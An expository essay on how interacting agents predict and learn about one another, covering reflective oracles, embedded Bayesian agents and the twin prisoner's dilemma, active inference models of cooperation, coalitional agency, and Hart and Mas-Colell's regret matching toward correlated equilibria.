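Here u stands for how much B values each outcome, with heads on the left and tails on the right. B can have only a finite number of predictions at this point, because they all come from B's initial beliefs and the moves so far. But B's tastes can lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability that they balance exactly is zero. Therefore, at least one player is predicting badly in every round. This argument covers players who care only about the current round, but Foster and Young extend the conclusion to players who plan ahead, whatever learning rule they use.

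An outside observer may be able to predict play more easily than the players can. In games like matching pennies, if each player best-responds to the frequencies of the other's past moves, the long-run averages approach the equilibrium. A theorist can therefore forecast the averages, so the description question has a good answer, even though the players never learn accurate predictive models of each other.

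### "I predict you predicting me"

The underlying difficulty is a regress, because the best offer for the customer's agent depends on what the supplier's agent will do, which depends on what the supplier's agent expects from the customer's, and so on. Adding hypotheses doesn't obviously help. Suppose the supplier's list of hypotheses about the customer is missing the customer's best policy, and the supplier adds it. This changes the supplier's beliefs, so its own best policy may change to one that the customer hasn't listed. If the customer adds that policy, the customer's best policy may change in turn. To avoid this, the agents need a list that already contains the best policies of agents who use that list.

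AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, roughly speaking lists every computer program as a possible model of its environment. It gives more weight to shorter programs and plans optimally against the weighted mixture. But no computer program can carry out AIXI's calculation, so AIXI is not on its own list. When two AIXI agents meet, neither has a "grain of truth" about the other, meaning that neither agent's list includes the other agent.

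In 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues found a way around this with reflective oracles. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. It works like this:

1. Every agent is a program that can toss coins and consult the oracle.
2. An agent can ask whether some program, given a certain history, will output 1 with a probability greater than p. The program may be another agent or the one that is asking.
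3. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.
4. By starting with p = 1/2 and repeatedly halving the remaining range, an agent can find any probability as precisely as it likes. Ten questions narrow it down to a thousandth.

The random answers in step 3 prevent contradictions. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of the answer. It would output 0 after a definite yes and 1 after a definite no, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

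The same thing happens in matching pennies when the two players play for a dollar. A asks whether B will play heads with probability above 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is yes. B asks the same about A, and plays tails if the answer is yes. If A were certain to play heads, B would play tails, and A would then have played tails. Every pair of definite answers leads to a contradiction like this. The only consistent solution is that each plays heads with probability 1/2, which is the Nash equilibrium. This avoids the regress because neither player has to simulate the other's reasoning.

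*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) studies a Bayesian agent whose list of possible worlds contains all programs with access to a reflective oracle. It proves that the agent's best policy is also such a program, so the list includes worlds that contain other Bayesian agents of equal power. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) improves the proofs and uses the same methods to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

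These results do not contradict Foster and Young. Even an infinite numbered list of all programs can't cover every point in a continuous range of tastes. Almost every opponent in the snack game therefore has tastes that no program on the list describes exactly, so the grain of truth is missing.

### Predicting one's own actions

An ordinary model-based agent predicts the results of its actions but not the actions themselves. Meulemans and colleagues give their agents hypotheses about whole "universes", each specifying both how the agent acts and how everything else responds. They call these agents embedded because each agent is part of the world it models.

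An ordinary Bayesian agent revises its weights only after an observation, while an embedded agent also revises them after its own action. If the embedded agent cooperates, it gives less weight to universes in which it was likely to defect, and so to whatever those universes implied about other agents. Its own choice can therefore be evidence about what others will do, although the choice has no influence on them.

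This evidence is worth something only if the agents resemble each other. They may run on the same base model, or they may have arrived separately at the same solution to a similar task. Meulemans and colleagues measure the resemblance by

S = log [ w(policy and environment together) / (w(policy) × w(environment)) ],

where w is the agent's prior probability and the environment includes the other agents. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it will turn out to be a cooperator or a defector, and is certain that its co-player is a copy. The universe in which both cooperate has a probability of 1/2. If the two were independent it would be 1/4, so S is the logarithm of 2, or 1 bit. When S is zero in every universe, the embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

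Meulemans and colleagues use Occam's razor to explain why an agent should expect such resemblances. A universe with two copies of one program takes about half as long to describe as a universe with two unrelated programs of similar complexity, so a prior that favours short descriptions favours universes with copies. They prove that a standard prior of this kind always links an agent's policy to its environment to some extent. They also show that, averaged over the agent's own prior, predictions that use these links are never worse than predictions that ignore them. This second result is of little help to an agent that overestimates how many others are like it, because the average is taken over that agent's own mistaken prior.

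### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The philosophical literature has a test case for this way of reasoning. An agent plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself and cares only about its own points. Suppose that the twin makes the same move as the agent with probability p, whichever move that is. With the usual payoffs,

- cooperating yields 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for an expected 3p, and
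- defecting yields 1 with probability p and 5 otherwise, for an expected p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

Cooperating is better when 3p > 5 − 4p, which means p > 5/7, or about 0.71. With a perfect twin (p = 1), cooperating yields 3 points and defecting 1. With a co-player whose move is unrelated to the agent's (p = 1/2), cooperating yields 1.5 points on average and defecting 3. Even at p = 0.6, cooperating yields only 1.8 on average and defecting 2.6.

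The agent doesn't have to know in advance that it is facing a twin. Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated version with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in which both agents care only about the current round. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being an identical copy, and the remaining probability to it being an unrelated program. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff once the probability of a copy exceeds 1/2.

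Suppose that α is 0.1 and that an unrelated program has an even chance of defecting in each of the first few rounds. Both agents begin by defecting. Because they are identical, they make the same move every time, and each matching defection is evidence that they are copies. The probability they assign to being copies rises from 0.1 to 0.18, 0.31, 0.47 and, after four rounds, 0.64. In the fifth round both switch to cooperation, and they keep cooperating from then on.

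If α is too small, however, they defect forever. Some unrelated programs also defect every time, and the agents can't rule these out by watching more defections. So two pairs of agents with the same algorithm and payoffs can reach opposite outcomes solely because their priors differ.

### Is a choice evidence or a cause?

Many philosophers think that this reasoning is a mistake. According to causal decision theory, an agent should judge an action by its effects, and the agent's move does not affect the twin's. Let q be the probability that the twin cooperates. Defecting then has an expected payoff of 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q and cooperating has one of 3q, so defecting is better by 1 + q whatever q is. In evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by the outcome it would expect on learning that it had taken that action. A causal theorist may answer that people who take cough medicine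 are more likely to have a cough, but avoiding the medicine does not cure the cough.

Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory is correct for an agent outside the system it models, because that agent's actions are interventions from outside. An embedded agent's deliberation is itself a process within the universe, and treating it as an intervention would mean discarding good evidence about similar agents. The agent would predict less accurately and earn 1 point when it could have earned 3.

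The reply shows that two evidential agents do better against each other than two causal agents do. Causal theorists can accept this and still hold that each individual agent would have gained by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues also say they chose the evidential rule partly because it suits today's predictive models, which estimate conditional probabilities, and partly because it opens up new ways to cooperate. The resulting cooperation is therefore not independent support for the rule.

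The dispute may matter less to a developer. A developer who installs the same program in two agents causes both of their moves, so ordinary causal reasoning is enough to prefer a program that cooperates with its copies. If the agents can read each other's code, they can condition their cooperation on it, as in the theory of program equilibrium. Agents can also reason their way to cooperation without predicting themselves. Meulemans and colleagues describe ordinary Bayesian agents that consider the hypothesis that their environment copies their moves. If they give this hypothesis enough prior weight, they also cooperate with their twins. Their belief is false, since nothing copies them, but their moves follow the same pattern.

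### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium even between twins, because that concept holds the other player's strategy fixed. Meulemans and colleagues propose two alternatives.

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response according to its own predictive model, which treats the agent's own action as evidence, and nothing that happens contradicts any agent's model. Two agents who each believe "I cooperate if and only if my opponent does" are in such an equilibrium when both cooperate. The agents' beliefs may differ, and they may be wrong about what would have followed from actions nobody took.

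In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents share one account of how their policies depend on one another, for example that they are twins running the same program. Each agent's policy must be a best response to the others' actual policies, and the shared account determines what would happen if the agent took an action it never takes. If, under this account, the others' policies would stay the same, the result is a Nash equilibrium. If the twins would always match, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium.

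The main convergence theorem concerns infinitely repeated games in which everyone sees all the moves and knows their own payoffs. It has three further conditions:

- Each agent's prior contains a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent itself.
- Each agent gives every possible finite history a positive probability, so that it can work out what would follow from an action it doesn't expect to take.
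- Each agent plays an exact best response to its current predictions.

Under these conditions, for any margin ε > 0, there is a time after which the agents are within ε of a subjective embedded equilibrium with probability greater than 1 − ε. If they share a predictive model, their play comes close to an embedded equilibrium. As with Kalai and Lehrer's result, the agents may converge to mutual defection.

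The guarantee is much weaker in more realistic settings, where agents see different things and have to learn what rewards their actions bring. There they converge only to a subjective equilibrium that allows for their private information. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Suppose the customer's agent is convinced that any offer below 11 dollars would ruin its company. It never makes one, so it never finds out that the supplier would have accepted 10. The problem can be worse for an embedded agent, because it may take its own low offer as a sign that it lives in a bad universe. Deliberate experimentation could correct such beliefs, but random experiments can also do lasting damage.

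### Ideal agents and trained networks

Nobody can build these agents, because they consult oracles that no computer can implement, and their exact Bayesian updates would usually be intractable anyway. Some reflective oracles are "limit computable", which means a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but one can't in general tell when they have settled.

All the agents also have to use the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this gives them a kind of "precomputed consistency". In matching pennies, the oracle had already computed the equilibrium before either player queried it. Two companies' negotiating agents, if they come from different developers, have no shared oracle, and the theory leaves open how they could arrive at consistent predictions without one.

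Meulemans and colleagues defend the theory as an ideal that real systems might approximate. They also construct a second oracle that is closer to a trained network, since it answers questions only about the predictions of one universal predictor. This oracle requires all agents to share a prior and lets them plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Like the oracle, a network trained on records of agents who predict each other avoids the regress, because it returns a forecast without simulating anyone. Step-by-step reasoning about what the other side expects can then improve an imperfect forecast through further computation, though it adds no new information.

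But a network of this kind will probably not have a grain of truth, which all the convergence theorems require. Meulemans and colleagues say they don't know whether the benefits would fade gradually or disappear without it. This is an empirical question, and the same group followed the theory with an experiment on repeated dilemmas in 2026.

### Are beliefs and intentions still there?

The theory sounds partly as if it describes mental states. Its agents have beliefs, and Meulemans and colleagues credit them with "infinite-order theory of mind". The beliefs are probabilities assigned to universes, and the theory of mind is a set of mutual predictions that are consistent at every level. An agent can have both without separately representing what a co-player wants or believes. The customer's agent, for example, has a hypothesis about the supplier that is a whole program. If that program contains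 beliefs about vegetable prices, the agent may predict their effects without ever identifying them.

This covers most of what the intentional view asks of beliefs. A Bayesian firm in the Cournot example could list the cooperative rival and the high-cost rival as separate hypotheses and predict the response of each. Goals appear as rewards, at least for the agent itself. (Active inference, another predictive theory, goes further and puts the goals into the predictive model.)

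It is less clear that an embedded agent has intentions. If it predicts that it will pay a supplier on Friday, it can plan the rest of its spending around this prediction, which is part of what an intention does in Bratman's theory. But the prediction gives it no reason to pay. If a better use for the money turns up on Thursday, the agent recalculates and changes its forecast. Unlike a partner in Levesque and colleagues' sense, it does not owe the supplier a warning, and it will send one only if it expects the warning to increase its own reward.

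In a long relationship, the agent will often expect to gain from warning a supplier, because a supplier who gets no warning is likely to ask for payment in advance next time. The agent then behaves much as a committed partner would, and whether it has an intention depends on how intention is defined. The two can behave differently when the contract is about to end or when nobody would notice a breach. A committed partner still has a reason to pay then, while the embedded agent pays only if it still expects paying to earn it the most. It might expect this if, for instance, it takes its own honesty as evidence that a similar supplier will be honest too.

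## Active inference: beliefs and goals in a single predictive model

The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues predict their own actions as well as everyone else's, but their goals are still defined by rewards. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience developed mainly by Karl Friston, does not use rewards. An active inference agent's goals are predictions about what it will observe, and it acts to make those predictions come true.

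### Updating beliefs

The predictions come from a generative model, a set of probabilities describing how hidden facts about the world give rise to observations. Mancinelli, Torzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Digital Twins for Strategic Decision-Making using Active Inference*, apply the theory to firms in Cournot competition. Their agents' models have four main parts:

- how likely each observation is in each hidden state of the world,
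- how likely each state is to follow from the present one after a given action,
- which observations the agent prefers, and
- what the agent believes at the start.

The second part makes this an explicit world model, because the agent consults it to predict what its actions will lead to.

Suppose the customer's agent in the catering contract thinks it equally likely that the supplier's costs are low or high. A supplier with low costs would refuse 9 dollars with a probability of 0.2, and one with high costs with a probability of 0.8. After a refusal, Bayes' rule raises the probability of high costs from 0.5 to 0.8. In larger models the exact calculation takes too long, so the agent searches for a good approximation by minimising a number called the variational free energy:

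F = average of log [ q(state) / p(state, observation) ]

Here q is the agent's belief about the hidden state, p comes from its generative model, and the average is over the states, weighted by q. If the agent stays at even odds after the refusal, F is 1.32 bits. If the agent moves to 0.8, F falls to 1 bit. F can't fall below the surprise of the refusal, which is 1 bit because the agent had given a refusal a probability of 1/2.

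### Choosing actions

To choose an action, the agent needs a second quantity, the expected free energy. In the form that Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, give for a single step ahead, it has two terms:

G(action) = average of [ −log P(observation | preferences) ] − expected information gain

The first term measures the gap between the observations the agent expects after the action and the ones it prefers. The second measures how much the agent expects those observations to change its beliefs. Actions with a low G lead to preferred observations, teach the agent something, or both.

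To see how the terms trade off, suppose that a supplier with low costs always accepts 9 dollars, that one with high costs always refuses it, and that both accept 11. The customer's agent again starts with even odds. Its preferences give a probability of 0.6 to a deal at 9 dollars, 0.3 to a deal at 11 and 0.1 to a refusal. In bits, its two options come out as follows:

| Offer | Distance from preferences | Information gain | Expected free energy |
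|---|---|---|---|
| 9 dollars | 2.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 11 dollars | 1.74 | 0.00 | 1.74 |

The agent offers 9 dollars because the answer will reveal the supplier's costs, although the first term alone would lead it to offer 11. If the supplier refuses, the agent then offers 11, because a second offer of 9 would reveal nothing more and be refused again, for a total of 3.32.

(Friston and colleagues also split the same total into "risk" and "ambiguity". Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between expected and preferred observations. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. One can't take risk from one split and information gain from the other, because that would reward uncertain outcomes twice.)

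The probability of 0.6 for a deal at 9 dollars expresses a preference, whereas the agent's actual forecast if it offers 9 dollars is 1/2. If the supplier refuses, the agent changes its belief about the supplier's costs but not the 0.6. Mancinelli and colleagues point out that most active inference models keep preferences fixed or change them on a schedule. The researchers add a mechanism that learns preferences from experience. The theory therefore expresses beliefs and goals as probabilities but keeps them distinct. An adherent of the intentional view could say that the agent has both, in separate tables. As with the embedded agents, it is less clear that the agent has intentions, because it can revise its plans after every observation.

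The agent's curiosity also needs an explanation. Friston's theory is supposed to derive perception and action from one principle, yet the agent minimises variational free energy when it perceives and expected free energy when it plans. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, show that the two can be combined. They add terms to the generative model that favour informative plans, and minimising variational free energy then also minimises expected free energy plus a penalty for complexity. But they choose the added terms to get this result, so it doesn't follow that every good predictor will be curious. Their largest test uses a single agent on an eight-by-eight grid.

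### Models of other agents

Earlier active inference models of cooperation mostly assumed that all agents had the same generative model, and often the same goals. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its agent keeps four sets of beliefs: about itself, about the world, about the other agent, and about what the other agent believes about the world. It can therefore know that a tree has no apples and still expect the other agent to look there.

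To plan, the agent works out what the other agent is likely to do, given that agent's beliefs and goals. It evaluates its own options against each of those possible actions, predicts what both agents would then observe, and repeats the process for the next step. It uses the other agent's preferences only to predict that agent's moves, and judges the outcome by its own preferences.

Pitliya and colleagues tried this on a three-by-three grid. In one task, two agents had to swap corners, and if they entered the same cell they were permanently stuck. Without theory of mind, both headed for the centre and got stuck. When one agent had theory of mind, it predicted the other's route and went around. In the other task, both agents knew of one apple. Without theory of mind, both went for it and one got nothing. When one agent had theory of mind, it looked elsewhere and found another apple.

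The collision is weaker evidence for the value of theory of mind than it seems. The agents without theory of mind assumed that the other was equally likely to make any legal move, so they forecast its moves badly. A simple record of the other's usual route might have prevented the collision just as well. Pitliya and colleagues also gave their agent the other's goals, which it would normally have to infer, and they report illustrative runs without statistics. No agent in either task gained at the other's expense the way a defector does.

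*Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024) studies games with sharper conflicts. Each agent separately estimates how likely each co-player is to cooperate, and combines these estimates only when it plans. Splitting a model up like this is called factorising. Each agent converts its own payoffs into preferences, so that an outcome worth one point more gets about 2.7 times the probability. It doesn't know its co-players' payoffs.

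The agents played 500 rounds of Chicken, where each player would like to be the only one to defect but mutual defection is worst for both. They then played 500 rounds of Stag Hunt, where everyone does best if all cooperate but defecting is safer for a player who doubts the others. In the three-player version, all three cooperated by the end of each of 50 runs when two hunters were enough to catch the stag, but every run ended in defection when all three were needed. But if the players went through the easier version first, the trust they built helped them cooperate in the harder one, so the same predictive machinery could produce cooperation or defection depending on what the agents had experienced together.

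### Communicating by sharing parts of a model

In all these tests the agents only watch one another. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents could also communicate by sharing parts of their generative models. In its example, a person alone in a dark room with an elephant has to feel a tail, then some legs, then a trunk before concluding what the animal is. Six people spread around the room can call out what they feel and reach the same conclusion much sooner. This works because they already share the concepts of tail, leg and trunk, and have words for them.

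In the proposal for machines, a message contains a probability distribution, a label for the part of the model it applies to, and its origin. The two catering agents might share the part about vegetable prices. If the supplier's agent sent its forecast for next month, the customer's agent could combine that forecast with its own, as if it had made the supplier's observations itself.

But the supplier gains if the customer expects high prices, so its agent has a reason to exaggerate, and nothing in the message format would stop it. The people in the dark room have no such reason, because they all want to know what the animal is. Signalling theory addresses when such messages are credible. Friston and colleagues rated the practical demonstration of shared intelligence as "aspirational".

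The proposal also leaves open where the common concepts come from. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, start with two agents that have different senses and no common vocabulary, but attend to the same object. One proposes a word for the object, and the other accepts or rejects it depending on how well the word fits its private evidence. In a toy world of 256 objects in four categories, this exchange helped the agents agree on words and recover the categories. Taniguchi and colleagues say their model doesn't explain how agents come to have shared goals or intentions to communicate.

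### Predicting a co-player and valuing its outcomes

Whether good predictions are enough for cooperation when interests conflict is the subject of an experiment by Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*. Two agents play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. Each predicts the co-player's next move from the history of play and then favours the move with the lower value of

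G = (1 − λ) × G_self + λ × G_other

G_self is the negative of the agent's expected payoff, and G_other is the negative of the co-player's. The valuation parameter λ runs from 0, for an agent that cares only about its own points, to 1, for an agent that cares only about the co-player's. Baumann's α serves the same purpose on a different scale, where α = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5. An optional module learns the co-player's type, including how much the co-player values the agent's points.

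Albarracin and colleagues switched learning and valuation on separately. Over 25 runs, pairs of identical agents produced these results:

| Both agents | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, no learning | 0% | 100% |
| λ = 0, learning | 0% | 96% |
| λ = 0.6, learning | 95% | 0% |

The payoffs explain why learning alone didn't help. If the co-player will cooperate with probability q whatever the agent does, cooperating is worth 5λ − 1 − q more to the agent than defecting. When λ is 0, this difference is negative for every q, so even a perfect forecast gives the agent no reason to cooperate. When λ is above 0.4, it is positive for every q. The agents choose with some randomness, so cooperation in the simulations rose gradually with λ. When both agents had the same λ and learning was on, both cooperated in 20% of rounds at λ = 0.3, 53% at 0.4, 83%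 at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7.

An agent that cooperates for every q is easy to exploit. When an agent with λ = 0.6 played one with λ = 0, the selfish agent earned almost 5 points more per round, nearly the largest gap the game allows. Against a co-player that always defected, the agent with λ = 0.6 predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, because nothing it learned could change its λ. Albarracin and colleagues suggest, but have not built, an agent whose λ depends on how much the co-player seems to care in return, as α does in Baumann's agents.

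Prediction can produce cooperation even without concern for the co-player, when an agent plans further ahead. The agents in the table look only one round ahead. Suppose a selfish agent plans two rounds ahead against tit-for-tat and knows that tit-for-tat will cooperate next. Cooperating now and defecting afterwards would earn it 3 + 5 = 8 points, while defecting twice would earn 5 + 1 = 6, so it cooperates now. In the next round it plans again, the sums are the same, and it cooperates again.

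Albarracin and colleagues observed this effect in agents with λ = 0.3. Against tit-for-tat, planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised their cooperation from 47% to 95% of rounds. When the co-player had the same λ and hardly reacted to their moves, planning three rounds ahead lowered mutual cooperation from 20% to 14%. Prediction leads a selfish agent to cooperate only when cooperation benefits it, either because the co-player will reciprocate or, for Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agents, because the agent's own move is evidence of what a similar co-player will do.

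The experiment is weaker evidence for active inference in particular. Albarracin and colleagues' agents compute their moves directly from the payoffs, without using the table of preferred observations, and the researchers acknowledge that any design with separate prediction and valuation should behave the same way. The game is also very small, with two moves and four outcomes, but the number of plans an agent has to compare still doubles with every further round it looks ahead. That number would grow much faster for a negotiator that writes free-form messages, because it has far more than two possible moves.

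### Goals that compete inside one agent

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, admires how active inference unites beliefs and goals but objects that it has no account of strategic interaction between the goals within an agent. For example, a purchasing agent may want both low prices and reliable deliveries. If it weights each goal's recommendation by that goal's confidence, a goal that overstates its confidence gets more influence. Game theory deals with this problem between agents, and Ngo thinks a theory of agency should also deal with it inside them.

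The objection matters for cooperation because Friston and colleagues want to apply the same theory to individuals and the groups they form. A group of companies doesn't behave like one agent with a single set of preferences. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that when each player minimises its own expected free energy, the group's total is not necessarily as low as it could be.

Ngo's alternative, coalitional agency, treats an agent as a coalition of subagents that bargain over how to make decisions. They might settle on three procedures:

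- Subagents bet on what will happen, so that one that exaggerates the risk of late deliveries loses its stake.
- They bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the reward it brings, so that a bid above the expected reward loses money.
- They vote on what the whole agent should value, and can trade votes to reach a compromise.

The agent's beliefs would then be the prices in the betting market, and its goals would be the result of the vote. On the intentional view, agents need beliefs and goals before they can bargain. In Ngo's theory, the subagents need them too, but the whole agent's beliefs and goals result from bargaining.

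One counterargument is that subagents would do better to merge into a single agent that maximises a weighted sum of their goals, since any other arrangement could leave some of them worse off without benefiting the rest. Ngo replies that this assumes the subagents are honest about their goals and will keep to the deal after learning that it favours another subagent. Coalitional agency is still a rough sketch, and Ngo offers no proof that bargaining subagents would arrive at these procedures.

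## The case that learning rules and exchanged data are enough

Ngo's subagents need beliefs and goals before they can bargain. On the learning view, a designer can leave both out and specify only what each agent observes, which reward or loss its training uses, and how each result changes its policy. Apart from chance, these and the rules of the interaction determine everything the agents do. If the two catering agents keep their contract, the specification already accounts for it. Saying "the supplier wants to keep this customer" may help a person follow what is happening, but it adds no instruction to the program.

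One can specify any program, including the embedded Bayesian agents, completely without using the word "belief". So the learning view is a substantial claim only when the rules are simple and contain no model of the other agents.

### Robots without goals

*Intelligence without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) makes the case that a single machine can act without a model of the world. One of Brooks's robots had three layers of control, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the second made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places. Brooks argued that the robot has only these competing behaviours, and that an observer who says it wants to cross the room without bumping into anyone is supplying the goals.

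Brooks's *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) describes another robot, Herbert, which collected drink cans from offices. The part that found cans drove the robot until its arm was in front of one, but sent the arm no message. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and started reaching when they stopped turning. The two parts coordinated without either representing what the other was doing or why. But they had the same designer and no conflict of interest, unlike a customer and a supplier.

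Brooks accepted some kinds of representation. A later history of his paper, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply to critics who thought he wanted robots with none. In it, he allowed "partial models of the world" but rejected explicit representations of goals. His objection therefore counts more against the intentional view than against the predictive one.

### Regret matching

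A mathematical result supports the learning view for agents whose interests conflict. It is easiest to follow in Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or dare. The table gives driver A's points first.

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The economists Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), proposed that players choose their moves by regret. In the simplest version, a player does the following after each round:

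1. It adds up the points it has earned so far.
2. For each action, it works out the total it would have earned by always taking that action, if the other player's moves had been the same.
3. It subtracts the actual total from each of these. The result is its regret for that action, or zero if the result is negative.
4. In the next round, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to the regret for it.

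Suppose that in ten rounds, both drivers dared in three, A alone dared in two, and both swerved in five. A earned 0 + 14 + 30 = 44 points. B swerved in seven rounds and dared in three, so A would have earned 49 points by always daring and 48 by always swerving. A's regrets are therefore 5 for daring and 4 for swerving, so it dares in the next round with probability 5/9.

A doesn't forecast B's next move and doesn't need to, because the average changes in its regrets, weighted by its present regrets, cancel whichever move B makes. If B swerves, A can expect 6 5/9 points. Its regret for daring then changes by 7 − 6 5/9 = 4/9 on average and its regret for swerving by 6 − 6 5/9 = −5/9, so the weighted sum is 5 × 4/9 − 4 × 5/9 = 0. If B dares, A can expect 8/9 of a point. The changes are then −8/9 and 10/9, and the weighted sum is again −5 × 8/9 + 4 × 10/9 = 0.

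If we plot the two regrets as a point on a plane, the average step in each round is therefore at a right angle to the line from the origin to that point, whatever B does. With such steps, the line's length after t rounds is on the order of √t, so the regret per round is on the order of 1/√t and shrinks to zero. In the long run, A does at least as well as it would have done by always daring or always swerving against the same moves.

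### What regret matchers converge to

When all players use such rules, they approach correlated equilibria, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. For example, a device could draw one of three outcomes of Chicken with equal probability: both drivers swerve, only A dares, or only B dares. It would then tell each driver what to do, but not what it told the other.

A driver told to dare knows that the other was told to swerve, so it earns 7 points by obeying and would earn 6 by swerving. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or dare, so it earns an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 points by obeying and would earn (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by daring. Neither gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium. Each driver earns an average of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 points.

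Without the device, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 in the symmetric Nash equilibrium. Daring and swerving are then equally good, and each driver earns 4 2/3 on average. If the drivers toss a coin in public to decide who dares, each earns 4.5 on average. The private signals do better because they let both drivers swerve in some rounds without either knowing that it could have dared safely.

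In general, a probability distribution over the combinations of moves is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player and every two actions j and k,

sum over combinations in which the player takes j of: probability × (payoff from k − payoff from j) ≤ 0.

If we replace the probabilities with the observed frequencies of play, the left side becomes the average amount the player would have gained by playing k instead of j every time. Play therefore approaches the set of correlated equilibria exactly when all such regrets disappear.

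Hart and Mas-Colell's main rule uses these finer regrets. A player looks only at the rounds in which it made the same move as last time, and calculates how much another move in those rounds would have added to its overall average payoff. It switches to that move with a probability proportional to the gain, and otherwise repeats its last move. They prove that if every player follows this rule, the frequencies of play converge to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. (With two actions per player, as in Chicken, the simpler rule leads to the same set.) The players' moves become correlated without a signalling device because they all react to the same history.

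Nothing in the procedure represents another player's beliefs, goals or next move. Hart and Mas-Colell write in *Simple Adaptive Strategies* (2012) that the players "neither develop beliefs nor reply optimally". Each player does need to see everyone's moves and to know its own payoff for each combination of moves. An adherent of the predictive view could call this payoff table a small model of the game, though it doesn't predict which moves the others will choose. The procedure in Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* doesn't require even the table. Each player sees only its own actions and payoffs and doesn't know how many others there are. It uses the rounds in which it took an action to estimate what that action would have earned in other rounds, and the players still approach correlated equilibria, at least approximately.

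Aumann (1987) reached the same set of outcomes from the opposite assumptions in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. He considered players who start from the same prior probabilities, receive different information, and each maximise their expected payoff given what they know. If all of this is common knowledge, the distribution of their moves is a correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that the long-run statistics of regret matchers and of fully rational players become practically indistinguishable. A theorist who sees only these statistics may therefore predict them correctly while describing the players as having beliefs, when the players are only keeping a few running totals.

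### How little the theorem promises

The set of correlated equilibria is large, and the theorem doesn't determine where in it play will end up. In Chicken, the average payoff per driver can be anything from 3.6 to 5.25 points. At the lower end, the drivers crash in one round out of five.

Regret matchers cannot settle on the distribution that gives each driver an average payoff of 5. If the three outcomes each kept occurring about a third of the time, neither driver would have any regrets. Under the main rule, both would then repeat their last moves forever, and the frequencies would move away from one third. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the frequencies either converge to a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises (here, one driver always dares) or keep leaving the set of correlated equilibria, though by smaller and smaller distances.

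*On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium* reports a similar result from a laboratory experiment in which people played Chicken. In some treatments average play was close to the one-sided equilibrium, and in others the players colluded. The players did respond systematically to regret, so the rule captures part of how people adapt.

The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma poses the more serious limit for a theory of cooperation, because its only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so no signal can make cooperation worthwhile. If two regret matchers play the game repeatedly, each one's regret for not defecting grows whenever it cooperates, and the share of rounds with any cooperation falls towards zero.

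They fail because the second step of the rule holds the other player's moves fixed. Suppose a regret matcher has cooperated with tit-for-tat for 100 rounds and earned 300 points. It calculates that it would have earned 500 by always defecting, but it would have earned only 104, because tit-for-tat would have retaliated.

The theorem concerns learners that judge each round on its own. A learner that observes the last round and receives credit for its long-run total could find out that cooperation earns it more without predicting any particular reply, and the experiments on repeated dilemmas test this. On the predictive view, the player's problem is that it lacks a model of how the other would have responded, but adding such a model is not the only remedy.

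### Not knowing what the others want

Nash equilibria are a smaller set than correlated equilibria, and simple learning rules have trouble reaching them. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) trace the difficulty to players not knowing each other's payoffs. They call a learning process uncoupled if a player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs, though they may depend on what the other players do. Regret matching and most model-free learning are uncoupled.

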